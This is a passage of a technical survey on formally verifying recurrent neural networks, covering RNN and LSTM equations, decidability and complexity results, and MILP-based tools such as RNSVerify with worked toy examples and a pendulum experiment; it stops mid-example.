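# Formal verification of recurrent neural networks: methods, tools, transition models and limits of scale

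## Recurrent networks and what it means to verify them

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Its output therefore depends on the current input and, through the hidden state, on everything earlier in the sequence, while a feed-forward network computes its output from the current input alone. Formal verification means trying to prove mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement on every input it could receive, not only on those that someone has tested.

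Recurrent networks are used for data that arrives in order. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, list language processing, speech recognition, financial forecasting and trajectory prediction in autonomous systems as applications. Control engineers use them to model uncertain dynamics and to control the system itself, according to Zhang and Xu (2026) in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*. They are also common in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that recurrent policies are the usual choice when an agent observes only part of its surroundings or has to work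 with other agents.

### The update equations

A plain RNN consists of two equations:

```
h_t = φ(W_x x_t + W_h h_(t-1) + b_h)
y_t = W_y h_t + b_y
```

Here x_t is the input vector at step t, h_t is the hidden state after that step, and y_t is the output. The weight matrices W_x, W_h and W_y and the bias vectors b_h and b_y are fixed after training. The activation function φ acts on each component separately. Common choices are ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which consists of two straight pieces, and tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The hidden state usually starts at zero. The network uses the same weights at every step, so a network of fixed size can process a sequence of any length.

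The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, called the most widely used kind of RNN, passes on a second vector as well, the cell state c_t. For verification both vectors count as part of the hidden state. The equations, as Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, give them with slightly different letters, are:

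```
f_t = σ(W_f [h_(t-1), x_t] + b_f)       forget gate
i_t = σ(W_i [h_(t-1), x_t] + b_i)       input gate
o_t = σ(W_o [h_(t-1), x_t] + b_o)       output gate
g_t = tanh(W_g [h_(t-1), x_t] + b_g)    candidate values
c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t-1) + i_t ⊙ g_t
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)
```

The square brackets join two vectors into one, and each W and b is again a fixed weight matrix or offset. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component. A gate is therefore a vector of fractions that sets how much of each component of another vector passes through. For example, if a single unit has a stored cell value of 2, a forget gate at 0.9, an input gate at 0.5 and a candidate value of −0.4, its new cell value is 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 1.6. With the output gate at 0.5, its new hidden value is 0.5 × tanh(1.6), or about 0.46.

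A plain RNN multiplies computed values only by fixed weights. An LSTM's gates also multiply computed values by each other, so both factors vary with the input. Lin and colleagues identify these products as the challenge in verifying LSTMs. The products are hard to bound because, as Ryou and colleagues explain, σ(x)·tanh(y) forms a curved surface over two variables that is neither convex nor concave, and no closed formula gives the tightest planes above and below it. Such formulas exist for ReLU, sigmoid or tanh alone. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler variant of the LSTM with two gates and no separate cell state, also multiplies computed values together.

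### What a verification query contains

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, use a recurrent network small enough to follow by hand. It has one hidden unit, every weight is 1, and the output equals the hidden state:

```
h_t = ReLU(h_(t-1) + x_t),   h_0 = 0
```

This toy network keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero. The inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 produce the outputs 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. The input −1 produces 1 here but would produce 0 at the start of a sequence, so predicting the response to −1 requires knowing the earlier inputs.

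A verification query about an RNN combines the network with a set of allowed inputs, a horizon (the number of time steps to check) and a property of the outputs. By convention, the property usually describes a failure, and the verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an allowed input sequence that causes the failure. If the verifier proves that no counterexample exists, the requirement holds.

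For the toy network, Jacoby and colleagues allow every input between −3 and 3 and ask whether the output can reach 16 within five steps. The hidden state is never negative, so max(0, h_(t−1) + x_t) is at most h_(t−1) + max(0, x_t). Since max(0, x_t) is at most 3, each step raises the output by no more than 3, which gives h_t ≤ 3t and h_5 ≤ 15. Feeding in 3 five times gives 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, so the maximum is exactly 15 and the output cannot reach 16. A sixth input of 3 would bring it to 18, so the result does not hold beyond five steps.

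Verification can only check properties that someone can state mathematically. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of an animal classifier. Verifying that it is correct would require a formal definition of which pictures show a dog, and anyone with that definition would hardly need the network. Other properties are easier to state, such as that a small change to the input should not change the classification, or that a variable that crosses a critical threshold should soon fall back below it.

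### Open loop and closed loop

An open-loop query fixes the set of input sequences in advance. The standard case is robustness. A network that assigns a sequence to class j is robust at that sequence, for a radius ε, if class j scores higher than every other class on all sequences whose element at each step lies within ε of the original. Ryou and colleagues motivate this with a recording of the word "stop" that a network might classify as "go" after slight noise is added.

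Marzari and Marchesini work through a small robustness query on the same toy network. The original inputs are 1 and 2 and the radius is 1, so the inputs range over [0, 2] and [1, 3]. The property requires the output after two steps to stay positive. The hidden state lies in [0, 2] after one step and in [1, 5] after two. The smallest possible output is 1, so the property holds.

In a closed-loop query, the network's outputs influence its later inputs. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian et al., 2019) models the environment with a set of states, a set of observations, a function from states to observations, and a transition function that maps a state and an action to the next state. At each step, the agent receives an observation, the RNN updates its hidden state and outputs an action, and the environment moves to its next state. The requirement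 applies to the environment's state. In the paper's example, the state is the position of a cart on a track from 0 to 100, and the specification is that after five steps the cart is no more than 10 from the start.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extends this to several agents and to environments with more than one possible next state, all of which the proof must cover. It expresses requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for describing properties over time with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Some of these requirements have no time horizon, and verifying those is undecidable in general.

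The same network can fail an open-loop query and pass a closed-loop one, because an open-loop analysis also covers input sequences that the environment would never produce. Suppose the environment sends the toy network a negative input whenever the output is above 6, and otherwise sends anything between −3 and 3. A total of 6 or less can rise to at most 9 in one step, and a total above 6 always falls at the next step. The output therefore never exceeds 9, however long the system runs, whereas free inputs can push it past 16 at the sixth step.

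### Soundness, completeness and over-approximation

A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property. It is complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. An unsound verifier's results are not proofs, so designers who need speed usually give up completeness instead.

The exact set of values that a network can reach is often too complicated to describe, so a verifier can over-approximate it with a simpler, larger set that contains it, such as a separate interval for each neuron. If no value in the larger set violates the property, the property is proved. If some value does, it may be one the network can reach or an artefact of the approximation, and the verifier has to answer "unknown" unless it can refine the set.

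The toy network shows how this happens. Its output cannot rise by more than 3 between the first step and the second, by the argument that gave the maximum of 15. But a verifier that stores one interval per step has h_1 in [0, 3] and h_2 in [0, 6], and from these it computes a possible rise of 6 − 0 = 6. Both intervals are exact, but the verifier treats them as independent, even though h_2 can be 6 only if h_1 is 3. Terms for the errors caused by over-approximation vary. Lin and Hong call a robust input that the verifier fails to certify a false negative, while Marzari and Marchesini call a spurious counterexample a false positive.

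Hosseini and colleagues offer both kinds of procedure for queries with a fixed horizon. One pushes bounds forward through time and returns either "true" or "unknown". The other is sound and complete. It encodes the system exactly as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. This exact encoding requires the network and its environment to consist of linear pieces, as ReLU networks do. A MILP can only approximate the curved functions inside an LSTM.

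### Two things called a transition model

Marzari and Marchesini remark that existing methods for verifying recurrent policies typically rely on explicit transition models. The term "explicit transition model" can mean two different things.

One kind of transition model describes the environment, using equations or a table. Akintunde and colleagues use linear constraints relating the current state, the action and the next state. In Zhang and Xu's work, a second RNN approximates the controlled system, so the environment model is itself a network. A table is enough when the environment has finitely many states. For example, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) model the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*. The POMDP lists the states and actions, gives the probability of each next state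 for every state-action pair, and assigns an observation to each state. Several states may share an observation, so the agent needs memory.

The other object is a finite-state stand-in for the network. Bollig points out that an RNN is already a kind of automaton, since its update equation maps a hidden state and an input to the next hidden state. But it has infinitely many states. A finite-state controller replaces them with a small set of memory nodes. One table gives the probabilities of the actions for each node and observation, and another gives the next node. Carr and colleagues extract such a controller from a trained RNN by mapping the continuous hidden state to a limited number of codes and recording which code follows which. The review *Model checking deep neural networks* (2025) cites several studies that use finite automata in this way. These finite models are useful because a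 model checker, a program that checks every reachable state of a system against a specification, can work with them.

If all inputs are whole numbers, it is easy to write an exact table for the toy network in the environment that responds to high outputs with negative inputs. The hidden state can only be a whole number from 0 to 9, so the table has ten rows. With real-valued inputs, there are infinitely many states between 0 and 9, so any finite table has to group some of them together.

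A theorem about an environment model holds in the real world only as far as the model's transitions cover the real ones. If the theorem is about a stand-in for the network, it may not hold for the network itself, because the two may act differently after some histories. Carr and colleagues avoid this second problem by delivering the extracted controller, rather than the network, as the policy.

### Why the hidden state makes verification harder

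An open-loop query about a recurrent network with ten inputs covers a thousand input values over 100 time steps, compared with ten for a feed-forward network with the same number of inputs. The direct approach is unrolling, which copies the network once per time step to produce an equivalent network without recurrence. But the worst-case effort of verifying the unrolled network grows exponentially with its size, and Jacoby and colleagues note that sequences in real applications can run to hundreds of steps.

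Over-approximation errors pass through a fixed number of layers in a feed-forward network, but in a recurrent network they re-enter with the hidden state at the next step. Lin and Hong describe how these errors accumulate until the verifier can no longer certify inputs that are in fact robust. Precision can also be lost when a method treats related values as independent. Each hidden layer of a deep RNN combines the current value of the layer below with its own value from the previous step. In the closed-loop systems that Zhang and Xu study, both values depend on the same starting state, so Zhang and Xu keep them together as pairs.

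Because the interval verifier loses these connections, it can allow hidden states that never occur. If the toy network had a second hidden unit that stored the previous output, its hidden state after two steps would be the pair (h_2, h_1). The verifier would allow any pair with h_2 in [0, 6] and h_1 in [0, 3], including (6, 0), which no input sequence produces. A hidden state is feasible if some history that the system can really produce leads to it, so (6, 0) is infeasible. If the output layer triggered an emergency stop whenever h_2 exceeded h_1 by more than 4, the verifier would report a possible emergency stop at this step, even though none can occur.

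A verification query for a recurrent policy has to account for which hidden states are feasible. Marzari and Marchesini hold the current observation o fixed and ask whether any feasible hidden state h gives f(h, o) ≤ 0, where f is positive exactly when the policy avoids the undesired action. With the same observation, an agent next to an obstacle may turn away after one history and drive into it after another. The answer therefore depends on which hidden states the verifier treats as feasible, and in a closed loop the feasible set depends on the environment and the policy's earlier actions. For example, the toy network can reach hidden states between 10 and 15 when its inputs are unrestricted, but not in the environment that returns negative inputs after high outputs. Marzari and Marchesini estimate the feasible set from recorded runs, since computing it exactly is intractable in general.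 An estimate that is too large causes false alarms, but one that is too small is more dangerous because it may omit a hidden state from which the agent hits the obstacle.

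## What can be decided in principle, and at what cost

Whether an algorithm can settle a verification query depends mainly on how long the network runs and how precisely it stores its numbers. The resulting limits apply to every possible tool.

### A fixed number of steps

A ReLU is either on, when it passes its input through, or off, when it outputs zero. Once the on/off pattern is fixed, a ReLU network is linear. Searching for an input that produces the pattern and violates the property is then a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2^n patterns, so checking them all settles the query.

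The toy network has one ReLU per step, so its five-step query has 2^5 = 32 on/off patterns. The pattern with all five ReLUs on gives the known maximum of 15. If the ReLU at step k is off, the total restarts from zero there and can reach at most 3(5 − k), which is never more than 12. For a network with 32 hidden units and 100 steps, the same method would require checking up to 2^3200 patterns.

The argument extends to closed loops. Hosseini and colleagues prove that verification is decidable for any LTL formula with a fixed horizon, provided that linear inequalities describe the agents and the environment. The number of variables grows linearly with the horizon, but the number of patterns grows exponentially.

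A cleverer algorithm might avoid most of the patterns, but probably not in every case, because the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody has found one, and most researchers expect none exists.

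Katz and colleagues published the NP-completeness claim in 2017 with their solver Reluplex. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, agree with the claim but found gaps in both halves of its proof. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues had used the violating input as the certificate, but they did not show that its real-valued entries could be written with polynomially many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU, and check it with a linear program. Their argument also shows that if a violating input exists, there is one with polynomially many digits.

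The other half of the proof encodes a known NP-complete problem, 3SAT, as a network. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes each clause as

```
1 − ReLU(1 − x_1 − x_2 − x_3)
```

replacing x by 1 − x for a negated variable. The result is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if all are false. Adding up the clauses gives the full count only when the assignment satisfies the formula.

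But network inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, and three inputs of 1/3 would satisfy the clause above. The 2017 proof included an extra output, ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a small ε, to exclude such values. Sälzer and Lange point out that it fails to exclude x = 2ε. Their replacement, ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, is zero only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues also fixed this error in a later version of their paper, but not the gap about certificates.

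Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output, or with only three different weights (zero, one positive and one negative). A plain ReLU RNN that has taken one step is a network with a single hidden layer, so verifying it is already NP-hard at a horizon of one. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs, which in an RNN is the number of hidden units times the number of steps, stays below a fixed limit.

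Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Bollig notes that proving safety, meaning that no counterexample exists, is coNP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check, but no known form of safety proof is always short.

For LSTMs, it is not known whether queries are decidable even at a fixed horizon. Bollig translates networks with sigmoid and tanh activations into formulas about real numbers that use addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Such formulas can also express the gates of an LSTM. The logician Alfred Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide all formulas of this kind, and Bollig lists the question as open. A positive answer would make fixed-horizon LSTM queries decidable.

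### No time limit

Verification is undecidable for requirements without a horizon, such as that a cart must never leave its track. This means that no algorithm gives the right answer in finite time on every instance. A recurrent network can simulate any program, so an algorithm that could check every such requirement on every network could also determine whether any given program ever stops. This is the halting problem, which is known to be undecidable.

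The simulation needs unlimited memory, and a network has only a fixed number of hidden units. It gets the memory from the digits of its numbers. A single number s between 0 and 1 can hold a whole stack of bits, with s = 0 for the empty stack:

```
push bit b:     s ← (s + 2b + 1) / 4
read top bit:   b = clip(4s − 2)
pop:            s ← 4s − 2b − 1
```

Here clip(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) limits any value to the range from 0 to 1. Pushing 1 gives s = 3/4, and then pushing 0 gives s = 7/16. To read the top bit, the network computes 4 × 7/16 − 2 = −1/4, which clips to 0, and popping that bit restores s = 3/4. Two such stacks can represent the tape of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. One stack holds the cells to the left of the machine's head, and the other holds the rest. A few more units store the machine's control state and select the next operation.

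Siegelmann and Sontag proved in 1995 that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate every Turing machine. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) restates the theorem with 886 hidden units and one network step for each step of the machine. One designated unit stays at 0 until the machine halts and then becomes 1. If the bad state is "this unit equals 1", deciding whether the network ever reaches it is the halting problem. The input in this version is a single repeated symbol, so the difficulty comes from the unlimited number of steps rather than the choice of inputs.

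Chen and colleagues apply this to ReLU networks used as language models, which assign a probability to every string. They construct a network from a given Turing machine. If the machine never halts, every string has a probability below 0.12, and if it does halt, some string has a probability of at least 0.25. So no algorithm can decide in general whether some string has a probability above a given threshold. The problem becomes NP-complete when the search is limited to strings of polynomial length and the network's probabilities add up to one.

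They also show that no algorithm can decide whether two recurrent networks assign the same probabilities. In their proof the second network is trivial: it ends the string with probability 1/2 at every step, as a one-state automaton could. So there is no general test of whether a finite-state model reproduces a network exactly, even when the model has a single state. (Some networks recognise languages that no finite automaton can represent at all.)

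Bounding the hidden values does not make the problem decidable. Bollig gives a different undecidability proof, for ReLU networks with a sigmoid output, in which every hidden value is a probability. It uses Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. Given a set of pairs of binary strings, the problem is to determine whether some sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, has first strings that join into the same text as its second strings. The network stores each text as a binary fraction. Reading a bit u changes the stored value p to (u + p)/2, which moves the old digits one place to the right. From the two fractions p and q, the network computes (p + 1 − q)/2, which equals 1/2 exactly when the texts match.

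Hosseini and colleagues use the result of Chen and colleagues to show that verifying LTL properties of agents in an environment is undecidable without a time bound. Their proof requires only one agent, which observes the full state, and an environment that copies the agent's action into its next state. The property to be verified is that some action eventually exceeds a threshold.

Hosseini and colleagues also reject an earlier undecidability proof for agents without memory, because it builds a discontinuous function out of ReLUs, which are continuous. The unbounded problem is still undecidable for these agents if the environment can store real numbers. An environment that copies each action into its next state can hold the Turing machine's stacks between steps, so the agent can be a feed-forward network with no hidden state.

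Undecidability means that no procedure works for every system, but particular systems can still be proved safe, and algorithms based on invariants find some of those proofs. If a ReLU system in a linear environment can reach a bad state, it does so after finitely many steps. Checking horizons of 1, 2, 3 and so on will therefore eventually find any violation, but the search never ends if the system is safe.

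### What finite precision changes

Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so a stack encoded in a unit's value soon runs out of bits. Each push adds two binary digits, so a unit with 32 bits for the fraction is full after 16 pushes.

A network with 32 hidden units of 32 bits each has 1,024 bits of memory and therefore at most 2^1024 hidden states, about 1.8 × 10^308. In a finite system, the shortest route to a bad state never visits the same state twice, because the steps between the two visits could be cut out. The unbounded question is therefore decidable, since it is enough to check histories of up to 2^1024 steps. Enumerating the states is still impractical, because a computer that checked 10^18 of them per second would need more than 10^290 seconds. In a closed loop, the states of the environment multiply the number further.

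Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, use the same loop-cutting argument for a related kind of network to show, more precisely, that the problem is in the class PSPACE. A search can guess one input at a time and store only the current state and a step counter, so the memory it needs is polynomial in the size of the network and the number of bits. Time remains the obstacle, since known algorithms for the hardest problems in PSPACE take exponential time. The argument doesn't rely on anything specific to their networks, so it covers RNNs too.

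Rounding also makes the deployed network compute a slightly different function from the same network in exact arithmetic, so a proof about the exact network does not automatically cover the deployed one.

### State-space models

State-space models, which Alsmann and Lange study, are a newer family of sequence models and an alternative to the transformers behind most language models. Each layer updates its hidden state by

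```
h_t = gate(x_t) · h_(t-1) + inc(x_t)
```

where gate(x_t) is a matrix and inc(x_t) a vector. For a given input the update is linear in the old hidden state, with no ReLU or tanh around it. The non-linear part, which Alsmann and Lange model as a feed-forward ReLU network, comes afterwards and computes the layer's output. One might hope that a linear memory would be easier to verify.

It is not, at least in general. Alsmann and Lange ask whether any input sequence makes the model output "accept", which is the search for a counterexample under another name. They prove the question undecidable using Minsky machines, simple computers with two counters that can add one, subtract one and test for zero. The model does not run the machine. It reads a proposed transcript of a run and checks it:

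1. One layer adds up the +1s and −1s to recover the counter values at every step.
2. Another layer recalls the previous control state from the digits of a stored number, and its feed-forward part tests whether each move was legal.
3. A third layer counts the illegal moves.

The model accepts if that count is zero and the transcript ends in the halting state. An accepted input therefore exists exactly when the machine halts.

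Their results depend on whether the gate is a constant matrix or a diagonal matrix that varies with the input:

| Restriction | Constant gate | Input-dependent diagonal gate |
|---|---|---|
| None | undecidable | undecidable |
| Precision grows with the logarithm of the input length | undecidable | undecidable |
| Bounded length, effort measured against the length itself | NP-complete | NP-complete |
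| Bounded length, effort measured against its number of digits | NP-hard, in NEXPTIME | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| Constant number of bits | in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete (from 6 bits) |

NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP in which checking a certificate may take exponential time. The row on logarithmic precision shows that a little extra memory is enough to restore undecidability, because a counter that reaches n needs only about log n bits.

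The main limits for RNNs therefore also apply to state-space models: verification is NP-complete at a fixed horizon, undecidable without one, and in PSPACE at fixed precision. When the gate depends on the input, the problem is PSPACE-hard even with only six bits per number. Alsmann and Lange prove this by encoding LTL formulas over finite sequences. Encoding the operator "until" requires the model to multiply its old state by a value from the current input, which a constant gate cannot do. For constant gates, they prove only NP-hardness when the number of bits is part of the problem, so verifying those models may be easier.

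### Measuring how much goes wrong

A single counterexample shows that a network is unsafe, but two unsafe networks can differ greatly in how often they fail. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, define the violation rate of a feed-forward network as the share of allowed inputs, rounded to a finite grid, that violate the property. Their exact algorithm uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a region contains any violation and whether it contains any safe point. If it contains both, the algorithm splits the region in half and repeats. On a small example with two inputs, it finds 8,951 violations among 10,201 grid points (87.7%), but it takes too long even for moderately large networks.

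The underlying problem belongs to the class #P, which consists of the counting versions of NP problems, where the task is to find how many solutions exist rather than whether one exists. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since the number of solutions shows whether there are any. A problem is #P-hard if solving it efficiently would make every problem in #P efficiently solvable, and #P-complete if it is also in #P itself. Marzari and colleagues prove that computing the violation count is #P-complete by matching violating inputs one to one with the satisfying assignments of a 3SAT formula. They take this matching from the 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues, in which the test that each input value is 0 or 1 is faulty and accepts other values. Using Sälzer and Lange's test instead restores the one-to-one match.

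Marzari and Marchesini extend the result to recurrent policies. Their fixed-observation query treats the hidden state as the input. They state as a theorem that computing the volume of hidden states that lead to the undesired action is #P-hard, and their proof sketch needs only a single time step.

Volume requires a slightly different construction, because isolated points have no volume. Values up to 1/3 can stand for false and values from 2/3 up for true, with anything in between counted as safe. Each satisfying assignment then fills a cube with sides of length 1/3, so for n variables the unsafe volume is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 3^n. Multiplying the exact volume by 3^n therefore gives the number of satisfying assignments.

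This proof treats every hidden state in the region as feasible, so the exact failure rate is hard to compute even when the feasible hidden states are already known.

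## Unrolling the network and solving the constraints exactly

The most direct way to answer a fixed-horizon query about a ReLU network is to encode the whole run as constraints and pass them to a general-purpose solver. Akintunde and colleagues built RNSVerify to do this for a recurrent agent in a closed loop, when they knew of no other method for verifying recurrent networks. RNSVerify is sound and complete, but practical only for small networks and a few steps.

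### From a network to a list of constraints

RNSVerify first unrolls the network, making one copy of the hidden layer per time step. The unrolled network contains only weighted sums, which are already linear constraints, and nonlinear ReLUs.

A ReLU y = max(0, z) becomes linear once its on/off state is fixed. The encoding therefore adds a binary variable δ, with 1 for on and 0 for off. If z always lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, four inequalities are enough:

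```
y ≥ 0
y ≥ z
y ≤ u·δ
y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)
```

When δ is 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = z. When δ is 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0. This is the "big-M" encoding, named after the large constant M that textbooks use in place of u and −l. If M is smaller than a value that can occur, the constraints exclude real runs and the proof is unsound.

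The environment comes next. For each step, RNSVerify adds linear constraints that connect the state to the observation, and others that connect the state and action to the next state. Finally it adds the negation of the requirement and passes everything to Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver. Any solution is a counterexample, complete with the states and actions along the way. If there is no solution, the requirement holds. (This is true in exact arithmetic. Gurobi uses floating-point numbers and tolerates tiny constraint violations.)

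To test whether the toy network's output can reach 16 in five steps, the encoding includes z_t = h_(t−1) + x_t, the input range from −3 to 3, and the four inequalities with l = −3 and u = 3t for each step t, plus the constraint h_5 ≥ 16. The five binary variables give 32 on/off patterns, but the solver does not have to try them. It first lets each δ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. Even this looser program has no solution, because h_5 ≤ 15·δ_5 ≤ 15, so the output cannot reach 16 in five steps.

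Other queries need case splits. Suppose we ask whether the output can rise by 3.5 between the first step and the second. The linear program has a solution with h_1 = 0, x_2 = 3, δ_2 = 2/3 and h_2 = 4, although the real network would give h_2 = 3. The solver then splits on δ_2. If δ_2 = 1, the rise equals x_2, which is at most 3. If δ_2 = 0, the output is 0 and cannot have risen. Neither case has a solution, so the output cannot rise by 3.5.

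Tight values of l and u are very important. With M = 100 in place of both bounds, the same linear program would allow a rise of 51.5, and a solver that starts from such loose bounds usually has to split more often.

The environment that answers outputs above 6 with negative inputs takes one more binary variable per step, e_t, and two inequalities:

```
h_(t−1) ≤ 6 + 9·e_t
x_t ≤ 3·(1 − e_t)
```

An output above 6 forces e_t = 1, and then the input cannot be positive. MILP solvers cannot handle strict inequalities, so this version also allows an input of zero, which does not change the maximum. The solver now finds no run with h_5 ≥ 10, while h_5 = 9 is reachable with the inputs 0, 0, 3, 3, 3. RNSVerify cannot handle this example because it requires the environment to have exactly one next state for each state and action. Its successors drop that restriction.

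### Two ways to feed in the inputs

An unrolled network must carry the input for step 5 past the first four copies of the hidden layer. Akintunde and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. "Input on start" multiplies every input by the input weights in the first layer and passes the products along. "Input on demand" passes the raw inputs along and multiplies each one at its own time step. The nodes that carry these values must not apply a ReLU, which would turn negative values into zeros.

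The two networks compute the same function but differ in size. With two inputs and 16 hidden units, the first layer of an eight-step unrolling carries 7 × 16 = 112 values for the seven later steps under input on start, and 7 × 2 = 14 under input on demand.

Both schemes also repeat a lot of work. The agent's action at step n depends on all its observations so far, so the algorithm adds a separate unrolling from the first observation for every n. An eight-step query therefore contains unrollings of lengths 1 to 8, which have 36 copies of the hidden layer in total. Eight copies would be enough, because the longer unrollings recompute hidden states that the shorter ones already contain.

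In the published figures, both schemes produce 273 variables and 336 constraints at one step. At eight steps, input on start produces 11,130 variables and 13,881 constraints, while input on demand produces 4,970 variables and 6,181 constraints. In both schemes, the number of variables exactly follows a cubic polynomial in the number of steps.

### The pendulum experiment

Akintunde and colleagues tested RNSVerify on Pendulum-v0, a standard reinforcement-learning task in which an agent tries to keep a pendulum upright. They trained a ReLU network with 16 hidden units that takes the angle θ and the angular velocity as input and outputs a force of −1 or 1. The pendulum starts between 0 and π/64 to the right of vertical (at most 2.8 degrees), with a velocity between 0 and 0.3. After n steps, it must be no more than ε to the left of vertical.

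Input on demand was faster in every test of four or more steps, and the two schemes were about even in shorter tests. The table below gives the solving times for input on demand, in seconds on a laptop processor. The second column, which is not from the paper, gives the pendulum's angle under the task's equations of motion if it starts upright and at rest and the agent pushes left at every step.

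| Steps | Angle if always pushed left | ε = π/10 (0.314) | ε = π/30 (0.105) | ε = π/50 (0.063) | ε = π/70 (0.045) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.046 | 0.247 | 1.068 | 6.092 | 0.125 |
| 4 | −0.079 | 2.176 | 5.359 | 0.182 | 0.198 |
| 5 | −0.123 | 10.04 | 0.293 | 0.317 | 0.294 |
| 6 | −0.178 | 13.99 | 0.367 | 0.357 | 0.359 |
| 7 | −0.248 | 31.93 | 0.497 | 0.488 | 0.478 |
| 8 | −0.334 | 0.689 | 0.660 | 0.696 | 0.703 |

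The solver took 32 seconds for seven steps but only 0.7 seconds for eight, probably because the property is true at seven steps and false at eight. The solver has to rule out every on/off pattern to prove a property, but it can stop at the first violating run if the property is false.

RNSVerify returned one such run at three steps and ε = π/70, in which the pendulum starts upright and at rest, the agent pushes left three times, and the pendulum ends at an angle of −0.046. If the agent keeps pushing left, the pendulum passes −π/50 at step 4, −π/30 at step 5 and −π/10 at step 8, the same steps at which the solving times drop.

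A false property can still take a long time to refute. On the same eight-step queries, input on start took between 240 and 693 seconds, since the solver still has to find a violating run in a much larger system. The fast refutations also make the tool's scaling look better than it is. Akintunde and colleagues write that it "scales well with the number of steps", but in the ε = π/10 column, where the property seems to hold up to step 7, the time grows from a quarter of a second at three steps to 32 seconds at seven.

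The proofs also cover only an approximation of the pendulum. Its equations contain a sine, so Akintunde and colleagues trained a ReLU feed-forward network to approximate them and verified the agent against that network. The network gives only one next state for each action, so the proofs don't account for its error. A model with several possible next states could account for it by allowing every state within a known error of the prediction.

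### What its specifications can express

A requirement in RNSVerify must state either that a condition C holds after exactly k steps, or that C2 holds within k steps and C1 holds until then. A condition can compare a state variable with a constant or with another state variable, and can join such comparisons with "or" but not with "and". The solver searches for violations, so the negated condition must be a list of constraints that all hold together. Negating an "or" gives such a list, but negating an "and" gives a choice between constraints. MILP could encode that choice with an extra binary variable, so the restriction is specific to RNSVerify.

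Some of the gaps are easy to work around. Two queries, one for each limit, can check that a cart is between 40 and 60 after five steps. Sixteen queries, one for each end of the track at each step, can check that it stays on its track for eight steps. But the requirement that the cart be between 40 and 60 at some point within five steps cannot be split into one query per limit, because a cart that jumps from 70 to 30 is above 40 at one step and below 60 at another without ever being between them. "Reach the target and then stay there" cannot be checked this way either, because it nests one temporal operator inside another. The same is true of any requirement without a time limit.

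### Encoding each step once

Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) avoid the repeated unrollings in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*. They give the hidden state its own variables at every step and constrain them to equal what the network computes from the previous hidden state and the current input. Moving from step 7 to step 8 then adds one copy of the network, whereas RNSVerify adds eight. The encoding is still exact, and the number of variables grows linearly with the horizon.

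For the toy network, this is the list of constraints given earlier, with h_1 to h_5 as shared variables. RNSVerify's encoding of a closed-loop version would compute h_1 five times, h_2 four times and so on, each time with new binary variables. The copies of each hidden state are always equal in a real run, but the solver has to derive this from the constraints.

Hosseini and Lomuscio also handle networks with several recurrent layers, which RNSVerify's unrolling does not cover, and environments with more than one possible next state. Their conditions may use "and", "or", "not" and weighted sums of state variables. They add a sound, invariant-based method for proving that a condition always holds. Their paper is a three-page abstract without experiments, so the first published timings for the recursive encoding came two years later.

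### Fixing ReLUs before the search

In 2025, Hosseini and colleagues adopted the recursive encoding and added a fast first pass that propagates interval bounds forward through the run. If the intervals do not prove the property, they can still help the exact solver. A ReLU whose input is never negative is always on, and one whose input is never positive is always off, so neither needs a binary variable. This is their version of adaptive splitting, and each ReLU it fixes halves the number of on/off patterns. The remaining ReLUs get tighter values of l and u.

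Their worked example has two inputs, both between 0 and 1, and one recurrent unit:

```
y_1 = ReLU(−x_1 + x_2)
y_2 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2)
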